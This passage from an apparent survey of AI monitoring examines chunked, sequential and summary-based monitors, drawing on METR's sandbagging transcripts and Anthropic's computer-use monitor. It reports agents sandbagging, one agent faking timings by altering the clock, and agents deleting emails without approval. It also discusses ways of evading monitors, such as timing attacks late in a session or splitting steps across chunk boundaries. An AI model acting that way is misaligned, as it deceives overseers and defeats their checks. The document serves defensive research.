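Hints and rearranged records still require one model to read the whole transcript, whereas a chunked monitor reads only one piece at a time. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers compared this design with a full-transcript monitor on agents that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing a task worse than they could. An agent that sandbags in a safety test can appear less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Sandbagging is hard to detect because the result often looks like an honest failure.

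### METR's labelled transcripts

The transcripts came from MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset METR built because it had no reliable way to check its own monitors. *MALT* (2025) describes 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Reviewers read 2,690 of them and found problem behaviour in 1,676 and none in the other 1,014.

METR searched ordinary runs for sandbagging but found little beyond agents that gave up early. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways without getting caught in its code or answers, which produced 1,505 runs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, so METR had another model reword those passages, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. As a result, a monitor that reads the reasoning can often find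 a plain statement of intent.

### One model as both monitors

The researchers took 553 transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens, 293 of them harmless and 260 with sandbagging, and removed the message that had told the agent to sandbag. GPT-4.1 mini then scored each transcript from 0 to 100 in two ways, as a full-transcript monitor that read everything at once and as a chunked monitor that read 20 consecutive messages at a time. A message is a single turn, such as an instruction, a reply from the agent or a tool's result. The chunked monitor's score for a transcript was its highest chunk score, and the threshold for a flag was 50. A transcript whose chunks scored 5, 0, 85 and 10 would score 85 and be flagged.

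GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, but any of these transcripts fits easily in its 1-million-token context window. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, the model could find a planted fact anywhere in an input of up to 1 million tokens, though OpenAI adds that few real tasks are that simple. Because of this result, the researchers had expected the full-transcript monitor to catch as much sandbagging as the chunked one.

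### Results by behaviour

The chunked monitor did much better in three categories and slightly better in a fourth. The full-transcript monitor did better on only one transcript.

| Behaviour | Transcripts | What the agent did | Effect of chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial problem solving | about 50 | Held back the final answer, supposedly to help the user learn | Caught about 93% of the full-transcript monitor's misses |
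| Matching a weaker model | about 50 | Imitated a weaker model's confusion and mistakes | Caught about 86% of the misses |
| Refusals | about 50 | Declined the task, often on a pretext | Caught about 45% of the misses |
| Sabotage | about 50 | Spoiled its own work on purpose | Small gain |
| Reasoning about the task | 53 | Considered features of the task that had no bearing on solving it | Neither monitor caught any |
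| Giving up | 17 | Stopped with plenty of resources left | Neither monitor caught any |

These percentages are shares of the cases the full-transcript monitor missed, not recall. If that monitor's recall is r and chunking recovers a share c of its misses, the new recall is r + c(1 − r). On refusal transcripts of around 55,000 tokens, the full-transcript monitor caught about half. If chunking recovered 45 per cent of the rest at that length, recall would rise to about 73 per cent. On partial solutions of the same length, the full-transcript monitor caught almost nothing, so recovering 93 per cent of its misses would raise recall to about 93 per cent.

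The two categories that neither monitor caught make up 70 of the 260 sandbagging transcripts, which limits the chunked monitor's overall recall to 73 per cent. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because both monitors gave these transcripts scores close to 0.

Some of those misses are understandable. In one of METR's examples of reasoning about the task, the agent considers whether a question about an algorithm counts as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI research, then starts looking for the answer. METR calls this kind of behaviour potentially benign. To recognise that an agent gave up too early, a monitor has to know that the task was possible. METR knew this in one case because other models and people had completed the task, but that information would not normally be in the transcript.

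### The locality hypothesis

The researchers suggest that chunking helped most where the signs of deception were concentrated in a short stretch of the transcript, a property they call locality. A chunk would then isolate those messages, while the full-transcript monitor would have to judge them together with thousands of irrelevant tokens. Some of the transcripts they looked at fit this description, but they did not measure locality.

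The results on transcript length give little support to the hypothesis that irrelevant text dilutes the evidence. If it did, the full-transcript monitor should have done worse on longer transcripts. Instead, both monitors caught more of the refusals as transcripts grew, and the researchers saw no link between length and performance in the other categories. This doesn't rule dilution out, because a monitor that already misses almost all partial solutions in short transcripts can't do much worse on long ones.

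Chunking could also help when the evidence is spread throughout a transcript. In METR's excerpts, the agent that imitates a weaker model plans to continue "showing increasing frustration" before it submits a poor answer, and the agent that withholds a solution lists what it has done so far and plans to continue. If such statements recur throughout a run, the chunked monitor has several chances to detect one. Researchers could test which explanation fits better by marking the messages that reveal the sandbagging in each transcript and checking whether chunking helps more when those messages are close together.

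A short input doesn't guarantee detection either. METR's own monitors also read transcripts in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in each chunk so that the monitor knows the task. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the true time. A code comment described this as a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

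### How far the result carries

The experiment was a 30-hour project with a small budget, and the samples are small. If the full-transcript monitor missed 40 refusals, for instance, a measured recovery rate of 45 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 60 per cent.

A larger limitation is that the agents were prompted to sandbag. METR warns that these prompted examples are often obvious and that a capable agent could sandbag more subtly. METR's monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging when they could not see the agents' reasoning. The 2026 comparison therefore shows that chunks helped a monitor find behaviour that the agent had often admitted to in writing. An agent that performed like a weaker model without writing down why might leave nothing suspicious in any chunk. METR thinks catching such an agent could require comparing its performance across different tasks.

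A stronger model as the full-transcript monitor might narrow the gap, but the researchers did not try one. It probably wouldn't close the gap on much longer records, since Martin and Roger saw stronger models' recall fall with length. They point out that a misaligned agent could exploit this by waiting until late in a session to attack. Waiting would help the agent much less against a chunked monitor, which reads action 590 with no more surrounding text than action 10.

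### The cost of taking the highest score

A single false alarm in any chunk is enough to flag the whole transcript. The same problem arises in probes that keep only their highest token score. If the false positive rate is p for each chunk and the errors are independent, the rate for a harmless transcript of k chunks is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one chunk in 26 per cent of harmless 30-chunk transcripts (1 − 0.99³⁰). A company with 10,000 transcripts of this length a month, nearly all harmless, would have about 2,600 false flags to review. To keep the rate for whole transcripts at 1 per cent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.03 per cent of harmless chunks, or one in 3,000.

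The billing job would have even more chunks. If each of its 600 actions takes two messages, one for the command and one for the result, a 20-message chunk holds ten actions, or about 10,000 tokens, and the record splits into 60 chunks. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each chunk, the chance of at least one in the whole record would be 45 per cent.

This did not happen in the experiment, where the chunked monitor flagged none of the 293 harmless transcripts. Its scores were mostly near 0 or near 100. If harmless chunks almost always score near 0, the chance that one reaches 50 may be so small that even 60 chunks rarely produce a false alarm. Errors can also cluster within a transcript. A monitor that misunderstands one unusual task may wrongly flag ten chunks of the same transcript, but the reviewer still gets only one false alarm. If errors clustered perfectly, a transcript's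 false-alarm rate would stay at 1 per cent however many chunks it had.

However, even with no false positives on 293 transcripts, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent per transcript. At 10,000 tokens per chunk, the longest transcripts in the experiment would have had 15 chunks. If errors were independent across chunks, a false positive rate of 1 per cent over 15 chunks would become about 4 per cent over the billing job's 60.

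The harmless transcripts may also have been easy to recognize as harmless. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 harmless runs that METR's reviewers checked, while most of the sandbagging in the experiment came from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the researchers drew their harmless cases from the checked runs, they hardly tested the most likely source of false alarms, a weaker model failing without sandbagging.

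Reading in chunks would probably cause more false alarms on a company's ordinary traffic than on METR's records, because a monitor that looks for every kind of harm has more reasons to flag a chunk than one that looks only for sandbagging. If an agent deletes something because of a request made hundreds of actions earlier, the monitor would also see the deletion without the request, even if every chunk repeated the first five messages.

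METR estimates that it can handle a false positive rate of about 5 per cent when evaluating a model. At that rate, its best monitor caught 78 per cent of the sandbagging runs.

The researchers argue that no other way of combining the scores would have improved their results, because all the chunked monitor's errors were misses and taking the maximum gives the highest recall. This is true of averages, which cannot exceed the highest score. But a rule that adds up weak evidence could flag a transcript in which three chunks score 30 each, while taking the maximum would give it a score of only 30.

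### Chunk boundaries and overlap

In the billing job, with ten-action chunks, the upload at action 371 would be the first action in chunk 38. The upload names the password file, so the monitor could recognise the theft from that chunk alone. If the agent instead copied the passwords into a file called test-results.txt at action 370 and uploaded that file at action 371, chunk 37 would end with a file copy and chunk 38 would begin with an upload of what look like test results. Each chunk might score 20, and the transcript would pass, even though the two actions read together would plainly be a theft.

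Overlapping the chunks fixes this. If each chunk shares its last five actions with the next one, any sequence of up to six consecutive actions appears whole in at least one chunk, so the monitor reads the copy and the upload together. The number of chunks rises from 60 to 119, which nearly doubles the reading. If all the original chunks are kept, the extra ones can raise the highest score but cannot lower it, so recall and the false positive rate can rise but not fall.

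*WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of models that generate video, shows how much a score can change when a boundary splits an event. It measures how far the picture deteriorates by averaging over three-second windows. In one video the picture collapsed across a boundary, and the score was 0.468 with separate windows and 0.674 with overlapping ones. Over all the videos the two methods differed by only 3 to 7 per cent, so the overlap mattered mainly when a boundary split an event. A monitor can't assume such splits will be rare if an agent knows where the boundaries fall.

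Overlap can't put all the steps of the slower theft, at actions 40, 220 and 510, in one chunk. That chunk would have to hold at least 471 actions, more than three-quarters of the record, and the monitor would again be reading hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. The experiment tried only one chunk size, so it doesn't show how quickly the benefit of chunking fades as chunks get longer.

To connect distant steps, a monitor has to carry information from one chunk to the next. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) does this to judge whether agents have completed tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. Its evaluator reads the trajectory in overlapping windows with a checklist of requirements, passes relevant facts forward, and permanently ticks off each requirement once the agent has met it. The evaluator's verdicts on whole tasks matched human judgements 95 per cent of the time,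 compared with 90 per cent when the same model read the full trajectory with the same checklist.

The checklist made far more difference than the windows. Without it, the windowed evaluator agreed with people on only 22 per cent of tasks, even with a separate memory to carry context forward. A model that read the full trajectory without a checklist agreed on 32 per cent. The requirements of a food order are known in advance, but for the billing job, somebody would have had to list opening the password file as something to check before action 40, even though the migration required the agent to open it.

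## Judging step by step with accumulated context: requests split into harmless-looking parts

A sequential monitor judges each new request or action together with what came before, without needing a checklist to carry information forward. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tests this design on users who split a harmful task into parts and ask for them one at a time. A model would probably refuse the whole task, but each part looks harmless.

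### Reading each new request with the earlier ones

The paper's dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks, which include agent tasks, question answering and image generation. Each task has a version split into benign-looking requests. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the split versions succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper attributes this to safety training that focuses on the immediate prompt and not on where a series of prompts is heading.

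The monitor is a small model with a carefully worded instruction. Each time a request arrives, it reads that request together with all the earlier ones and judges whether they serve a harmful goal, so it can stop the series before the agent completes the last part. A monitor that judged each request alone would do badly, because whoever split the task made each part look harmless. GPT-4o could also read the earlier requests, since the parts arrive in the same context, yet it usually complied. So some of the monitor's benefit probably comes from asking a separate model directly about the whole series.

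One such monitor achieved a defence success rate of 93 per cent. It did better than Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90 per cent and delay by half. The monitors also remained effective when the researchers mixed in large numbers of unrelated tasks and used software to search for attacks that would evade them. The paper calls the defence "surprisingly easy", but its abstract gives no false positive rate, which matters because a monitor that gives a new verdict after every request has more chances to raise a false alarm.

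The defence may be easy partly because the monitor has little to read. A question or picture request is probably split into only a handful of prompts. Even 100 prompts of 100 tokens each, most of them unrelated to the attack, would total only 10,000 tokens, or one-sixtieth of the billing job's record. Robustness to unrelated tasks at that length is weak evidence of robustness over a run of 600 actions.

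### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each 1.3 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. A step of this kind might appear in 26 per cent of harmful runs and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so no sensible monitor would raise an alarm over it alone. If the steps are independent evidence, their effects multiply:

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × 1.3²⁰ ≈ odds of harm before × 190

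If there is one harmful run for every 10,000 harmless ones, the odds of harm after 20 steps are 190 to 10,000, a probability of just under 2 per cent. The run is still probably harmless, but it deserves a reviewer's time far more than a run picked at random. Harm becomes more likely than not after 36 such steps.

A monitor's flag multiplies the odds in the same way. If the monitor has a recall of 93 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, its flag multiplies them by 93, which is less than the combined effect of the 20 weak steps.

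A monitor that averages its scores loses this effect. In an example from *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 never reaches a threshold of 0.7, however long it lasts. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting attacks spread over several turns of conversation, instead keeps a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here Λₜ is the logarithm of the odds implied by the risk score of turn t, and κ is the average of Λₜ in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when the total G reaches a set level. Suppose κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk score of about 0.05, and every turn of an attack scores 0.08. Each turn then adds about 0.56, and the total reaches an alarm level of 5 on the ninth turn. Because the total can't fall below zero, an attacker can't use a long harmless opening to offset later turns.

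According to *SafeDream*, the total should stay near zero in harmless conversations. This is reasonable for short conversations, but random variation accumulates over long ones. If the scores of harmless turns vary independently around κ with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total averages about 1 after 10 turns and 9.5 after 600, which is well above the alarm level. An operator using this method on long runs would have to raise the alarm level or subtract more than the harmless average at each step, and either change would delay detection of real attacks.

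### Steps that are not independent

The figure of 190 is also wrong if the steps have a common cause. Suppose a company asks an agent to test its security. The agent looks for passwords, scans the network and tries to log in to machines, and each of its 20 steps is 1.3 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. The first step or two already suggest a security test, and the rest are what such a test normally involves, so the correct total may be close to 1.3. If the 20 steps reflect four independent facts, it is 1.3⁴, or about 2.9. A monitor that multiplied all 20 factors would overstate the evidence by a factor of 66 or more, and would probably raise false alarms about many legitimate security tests.

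To avoid this, a monitor has to ask how much likelier each step is under harmful conduct given the steps it has already seen:

total factor = ∏ₜ P(stepₜ | harmful, earlier steps) ÷ P(stepₜ | harmless, earlier steps)

The symbol ∏ₜ means multiplying together the factors for all the steps. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for an agent's work, but the formula shows why the monitor needs the earlier steps and not only their scores.

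Dependence between steps can also make the evidence stronger than multiplying their separate factors suggests. The billing job's slower theft has three steps, at actions 40, 220 and 510. If each step on its own is 1.3 times as likely under harmful conduct as under honest conduct, multiplying gives only 2.2. The true factor is far higher, because hardly any honest migration would contain all three steps with the passwords passing from one to the next.

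Some systems carry forward more information than a score but less than the full text. *DeepContext* (2026) updates a learned list of numbers after each turn of a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks chosen quantities, such as how far the conversation has drifted from its original subject and how much information the model has disclosed. Either could lose the fact that links action 510 to action 40 unless its design or training data covered that kind of fact.

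### The earlier text or a running summary

A monitor that keeps all the earlier text has all the information it needs to connect the parts. But by action 400 of the billing job, it must read about 400,000 tokens to judge one new action, and that amount grows with every step. At that length, it faces the same loss of recall that Martin and Roger measured in long coding transcripts.

A running summary keeps each reading short. After every action, the monitor judges the new material alongside the summary, then updates the summary. If the summary stays at 2,000 tokens and each action adds 1,000, the monitor reads 3,000 tokens each time, plus its instructions. But by action 400, the summary is only 1/200 as long as the text it replaces.

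Suppose that at action 40 of another migration, the agent lists the company's backups, and the output shows that every backup since March has failed. Nothing depends on this yet, so the summary contains only "checked the backups". At action 400, the agent deletes the old database. The migration plan includes this step, and the monitor infers from the summary that the company has a backup, so it allows the deletion, which destroys months of records. A monitor that still had the output of action 40 could have stopped the deletion.

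The summariser did nothing obviously wrong at action 40. It had to choose which of thousands of details to keep before it was clear which one would matter. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that a reader can't detect such errors from the summary alone. The words "checked the backups" don't show the monitor that the result was alarming.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, put this problem into mathematical form. One function turns the record into a message of limited length. A question then arrives, and a second function must answer it from the message alone. They prove that the minimum message length for a given maximum error rate is the same as in a known problem from communication theory, where Alice has the data, Bob has the question, and Alice can send Bob one message but can't hear from him. The monitor at action 400 is in Bob's position. Repeated summarising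 makes the problem worse, because each new summary can keep only the early facts that the previous one kept.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a set of 15,000 items, after telling it that they would later ask only whether a given item was in the set. Its error rate was close to that of random guessing and substantially higher than that of a same-sized Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions. The test is artificial, since few summaries have to represent 15,000 separate items, but it shows that a language model can lose the information needed to answer a question even when it has been told what kind of question to expect.

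### Instructions that disappear from summaries

The best measurements of this kind of forgetting come from summaries that agents use to continue their own work. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it, "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, software replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

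The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 violations occurred in those sessions. The agent broke the rule in 37 per cent of the sessions where the summary omitted the instruction and 8 per cent of those where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced violations from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction explains much of the misbehaviour but not all of it.

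Across a larger set of tests, the methods that Wang and colleagues tried kept only 17 per cent of such instructions on average. That average includes two simple methods that kept almost none and don't use a language model to write a summary. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7 to 98 per cent, depending on the setting. On one set of agent records, retention reached about 90 per cent with 10,000 tokens of text and fell as the text grew to 100,000.

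In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed stronger agents through many summaries. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The instructions for the summaries were to include constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

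Some of this increase may come from differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. If the runs that reached a thirtieth summary came mostly from GPT-5.3-Codex, the average would rise even if losses didn't increase within any run. The lost rules also didn't explain when agents started cheating, because the cheating began before the first summary.

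Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 requirements and restrictions. The next summary omitted 36.8 per cent of the restrictions on what to change, but only 6.2 per cent of the requirements for what to build. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the restrictions.

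A monitor's summariser has a different job from the agent's, and its operator can tell it to put prohibitions first, so these figures don't predict how much a monitor's summaries would leave out. They show that an operator shouldn't reuse the agent's own summary for monitoring, since it tends to omit the restrictions a monitor needs. Wang and colleagues used a separate extractor to list the user's restrictions and attach the list to every summary, which raised retention above 90 per cent in all three of their main settings. Such a list would preserve "don't delete anything without asking", but not the failed backups, because nobody had given an instruction about them.

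### Reading order in tests of failure attribution

Methods of reading long records can be compared on failure attribution, the task of finding the step at which a failed agent run went decisively wrong. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 contains 184 failed runs, averaging 22 steps. The paper introducing it compared three methods, in which a model read the whole record at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error.

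In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading everything at once found the exact step in 7.6 per cent of runs, reading step by step in 5.3 per cent and repeated halving in 3.4 per cent. Their own method first summarises segments of the record and uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with earlier instructions that might have caused the error, and answers from these. It found the exact step in 24.1 per cent of runs.

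They also tested five models on a subset of 200 runs. The table gives the share in which each method found the exact step.

| Model | All at once | Step by step | Repeated halving | Summaries, then original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 31.5% |
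| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 13.5% |

The three older methods differ by at most 4 percentage points for any model, or eight runs out of 200, so the subset gives no good reason to prefer one reading order. The new method leads them by much more for most models. It is less clear which part of the method produces this lead, because removing any one part lowered the score by an amount that could be due to chance.

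Repeated halving fails if any choice is wrong, because that choice discards the half that contains the error. Finding one step among 156 takes about seven choices. If the choices were independent and equally reliable, a success rate of 3.4 per cent would mean that each choice was correct about 63 per cent of the time.

Another problem with reading step by step is that a reader that stops at the first convincing error will often stop too early. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, but only one error in each run was decisive. The agent later repaired 62 per cent of the others. An online monitor would have similar trouble with an agent's honest mistakes, because it can't see whether the agent is about to correct them.

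Qi and colleagues built a system that reads the current step in full, the two before it in moderate detail and everything earlier in brief. It then checks whether the agent repaired each error. On 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps, the system found the decisive error in 24 per cent. Seven models that read the whole record at once found it in 7 to 17 per cent, and the best of them found it in only six fewer runs than the system did.

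These low scores partly reflect how hard it is to say which step was decisive. When two people independently labelled the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40 per cent of the time, and 38 per cent of the paired labels were more than 20 steps apart. *Who&When Pro*, another successor to the 2025 benchmark, avoids this problem by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a known error. It has 12,326 failed runs, but they average only 7.5 steps, according to Zhang and colleagues.

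Failure attribution also differs from monitoring, which makes these scores hard to convert into recall. The reader has the complete record, knows that the run failed, and has to name one step. A monitor has to decide whether anything harmful happened, and it can be useful without finding the exact step. Zhang and colleagues point out that a decisive error may not be recognisable when it occurs, and they did not test detection during a run.

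Their method still suggests a way to limit the damage from a running summary by keeping the original record and letting the monitor look things up in it. In the backup example, the words "checked the backups" in the summary would be enough to lead a monitor to the output of action 40 before it allowed the deletion at action 400. This would work only if the summary mentioned the check and the monitor realised that the result mattered.

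## Summaries of summaries: Anthropic's monitor for computer use

Hierarchical summarisation condenses each piece of a record only once, unlike a running summary, and a model then reads all the short versions together. Anthropic uses this method to monitor computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets its model Claude operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 paper by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the monitor works.

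Nobody knew in advance what misuse of the new feature would look like, and some misuse would be visible only across many interactions. A classifier trained to recognise known kinds of harm in single interactions handles both problems badly.

### From an interaction to a usage report

An interaction is one prompt and the model's reply. A prompt to an agent often contains the work so far, including screenshots, so a single interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A summarising model condenses it to a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. Like the bank-transfer ledger, the summary has fixed fields, but "what the user wanted" is much looser than a list of payments, so what gets left out depends more on the summarising model.

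A model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from the same user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harm, assigns a harm class and cites representative interactions.

Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 200,000 tokens each, or 60 million tokens in all. If each summary is 400 tokens, 1/500 the length of its source, the second model reads 120,000 tokens, which fits in a 200,000-token context window. Details visible only in a screenshot reach the second model only if the first model described them in its summary.

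The instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and tell the model to flag plainly harmful use even if it isn't on the list. Under this instruction, the monitor has at least once flagged something the list did not cover, attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. The tier of harm determines which users' activity goes to a human reviewer, and Anthropic can then warn or ban those users, so the system works after the fact. Anthropic also had classifiers in place at launch for problems it expected, such as the automated creation of social media accounts.

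Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour the monitor found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues took this as a sign that the existing safeguards were largely effective. They may be right, but the monitor would also have found little if the summaries had obscured misuse.

### The click farm

Sumers and colleagues illustrate harm in aggregate with a request to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake ad clicks. A single interaction can look the same in both cases. A classifier that scores each interaction separately will give most of them low scores and flag almost none for either user.

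Suppose the usage report draws on 300 summaries from one user. In 280 of them, Claude opened a page, clicked an advert and closed the page, across 90 sites with no obvious connection. Someone testing a website would return to the same few pages and want to know what broke. The second model can detect this difference because it reads the summaries together.

It can do so only if the summaries kept the right details. Summaries like "clicked an advert on a recipe site, then closed the page" are enough to reveal the pattern, but 300 copies of "tested a button on a web page" would make the fraud look like honest testing. The first model has to choose between these descriptions without seeing the other 299 interactions.

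Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a real case of this sort, in which a commercial operation used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients with political aims. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. A single decision to like a post is about as innocent as a single click, but the fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. The investigators used hierarchical summarisation alongside classifiers and Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups conversations from many users by topic. Anthropic doesn't say which of these first exposed the operation, so the case shows that the summaries were useful in an investigation, but not that they would have found the operation alone.

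By August 2025, Anthropic had extended the method to potentially harmful cyber use, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). That article gives automated influence operations as an example of what the method helps to spot.

### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of interactions, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original prompts and replies, which came from internal attack tests and real use. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it captured everything important). A rating of "Mostly", which allowed minor defects, counted as a pass. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, for deciding whether the interaction was harmful.

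These are good results for ordinary summaries, but they do not measure the monitor's recall. If one interaction in 1,000 is harmful, a summariser that omits the harm every time and describes everything else perfectly still scores 99.9 per cent. Anthropic's sample included attack tests, so it probably contained a higher proportion of harmful interactions than that, but Sumers and colleagues do not publish the number of harmful cases or a separate score for them. The tests also would not have included disguises that nobody at the company had thought of.

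The raters faced the same difficulty as the summariser, since a detail's importance can depend on interactions they are not looking at. In the click farm, a rater who compares one interaction with the summary "tested a button on a web page" may well call the summary complete, because it is only in light of the other 299 interactions that the identity of the button matters.

The ratings also do not show whether the summariser reads long interactions as well as short ones. Martin and Roger's monitors overlooked dangerous commands in transcripts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the summariser has to read interactions of similar length. Scoring summaries of long and short interactions separately would show whether summarisers have the same weakness.

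Usage reports were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences, which can't be confirmed or refuted from a single passage. The reviewers first read the report and, if they agreed that it pointed to possible misuse, read the prompts it cited and a random sample of the user's other prompts. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice. They then compared the harm classes with the reviewers' judgements, using recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful), and adjusted the instructions to improve the results. They don't publish the figures.

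Recall measured this way can be too high. Suppose 10 users are abusive, the reports on six of them reveal the abuse, and the monitor puts five of those six in a harmful class. A reviewer who reads the reports on the other four sees no reason to open their prompts, so those users count as harmless. Measured recall is five out of six, or 83 per cent, although the monitor has caught only half of the abusive users. To find the other four, reviewers would have to read original prompts from users whose reports showed no abuse.

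### Losing one trace in five

Small omissions matter most when harm depends on several unremarkable facts. For example, a user might set up a rental fraud over five interactions, with Claude doing one step in each. Claude saves photographs of a flat from a letting site, opens a new email account, posts an advert for a flat at a low rent, creates a page that takes deposits, and tells applicants that the owner is abroad and can't arrange a viewing.

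Each of these has an ordinary explanation. Suppose that each summary has a 0.6 chance of keeping the detail that matters, such as the fact that the photographs came from somebody else's listing, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all five details reach the second model is:

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

So all five details reach the second model about 8 per cent of the time. The second model can also fail to connect the details it receives. If it connected all five in 80 per cent of the cases where it received them, the monitor would identify the whole fraud about 6 per cent of the time.

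The fraud is much more likely to remain recognisable if fewer details are enough to identify it. At least four of the five details survive 34 per cent of the time, and at least three survive 68 per cent of the time. Summaries can therefore work well against repetitive misuse like the click farm, where losing 100 of 280 clicks would still leave an obvious pattern, but they can work badly against a plan in which each step happens once.

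The chance that all five details reach the second model also depends on whether they are lost independently. A summariser that tends to omit the source of downloaded files will omit it everywhere, while one with a better prompt may keep all five details. If all five were kept together in 60 per cent of cases and lost together in the rest, each detail would still have a 60 per cent chance of surviving, but so would the complete pattern.

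If their chances of surviving were independent, each of the five would need a 98 per cent chance for all of them to survive nine times in ten. Anthropic's completeness score is also 98 per cent, but it is the share of summaries that raters found adequate, and an adequate summary can omit the source of a photograph.

*SEAM* (2026) could be used to measure such losses. It is a benchmark of 3,000 computer-use cases in which neither the user's request nor any single screen reveals the harm, and it includes closely matched harmless versions. The agents it tested often carried out this kind of harm, although they refused when the request stated it openly. According to its analysis, this was mainly because the agents recognised the harm but did not act on that recognition. This is mildly encouraging for monitors, whose task is to recognise harm. A researcher could summarise both versions of each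 case and measure how often someone who reads only the summaries can tell which version is harmful.

### Citations as a way back to the record

The citations in a usage report let a reviewer check the original interactions. If the report on the rental fraud cites the interaction with the deposit page, the reviewer can open it, see what the page asked for and decide whether the summary described it fairly. This guards against invented or exaggerated claims, so Anthropic does not have to ban anyone based only on a summary of a summary. The reviewer also has much less to read, perhaps ten interactions out of 300. Sumers and colleagues add that the summaries have the same access controls as the original text, so summarizing a user's activity does not let more staff see it.

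A citation can only support something that the report mentions. If the first summary left out where the photographs came from, the report won't mention it either, and the reviewer will have no link to follow. The report may still cite that interaction as an example of browsing property sites, and a careful reviewer who follows that link could notice the problem by chance.

The random sample of other prompts is a partial remedy. If the five steps of the fraud are scattered among 300 interactions and the reviewer reads 20 at random, the chance of seeing at least one step is about 29 per cent, and the chance of seeing all five is less than one in a million. In the procedure Sumers and colleagues describe, the reviewer takes this sample only after agreeing that the report looks suspicious, so the sample gives no protection when the report looks harmless.

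### Summaries of transcripts that another monitor flagged

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a related tool, used in the company's internal monitoring of Claude Code. The computer-use monitor summarises activity to find suspicious users, but this "recursive summarization tool", which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarises only the flagged transcripts that remain after a filter removes false alarms. A researcher reads these summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

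The summaries determine what a person learns about the cases the first monitor flagged, but they cannot uncover any that it missed. Twenty transcripts are one in 500 of the roughly 10,000 weekly flags, so the researcher depends on the summary for nearly all the others that get past the filter.

Suppose the first monitor caught 91 per cent of subtle attacks, as in Anthropic's test, and the filter, the summary and the researcher each caught 95 per cent of the attacks passed on to them. The four stages together would then catch 78 per cent. The 95 per cent is invented, because Anthropic publishes no figures for the later stages.

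### An independent test on older models

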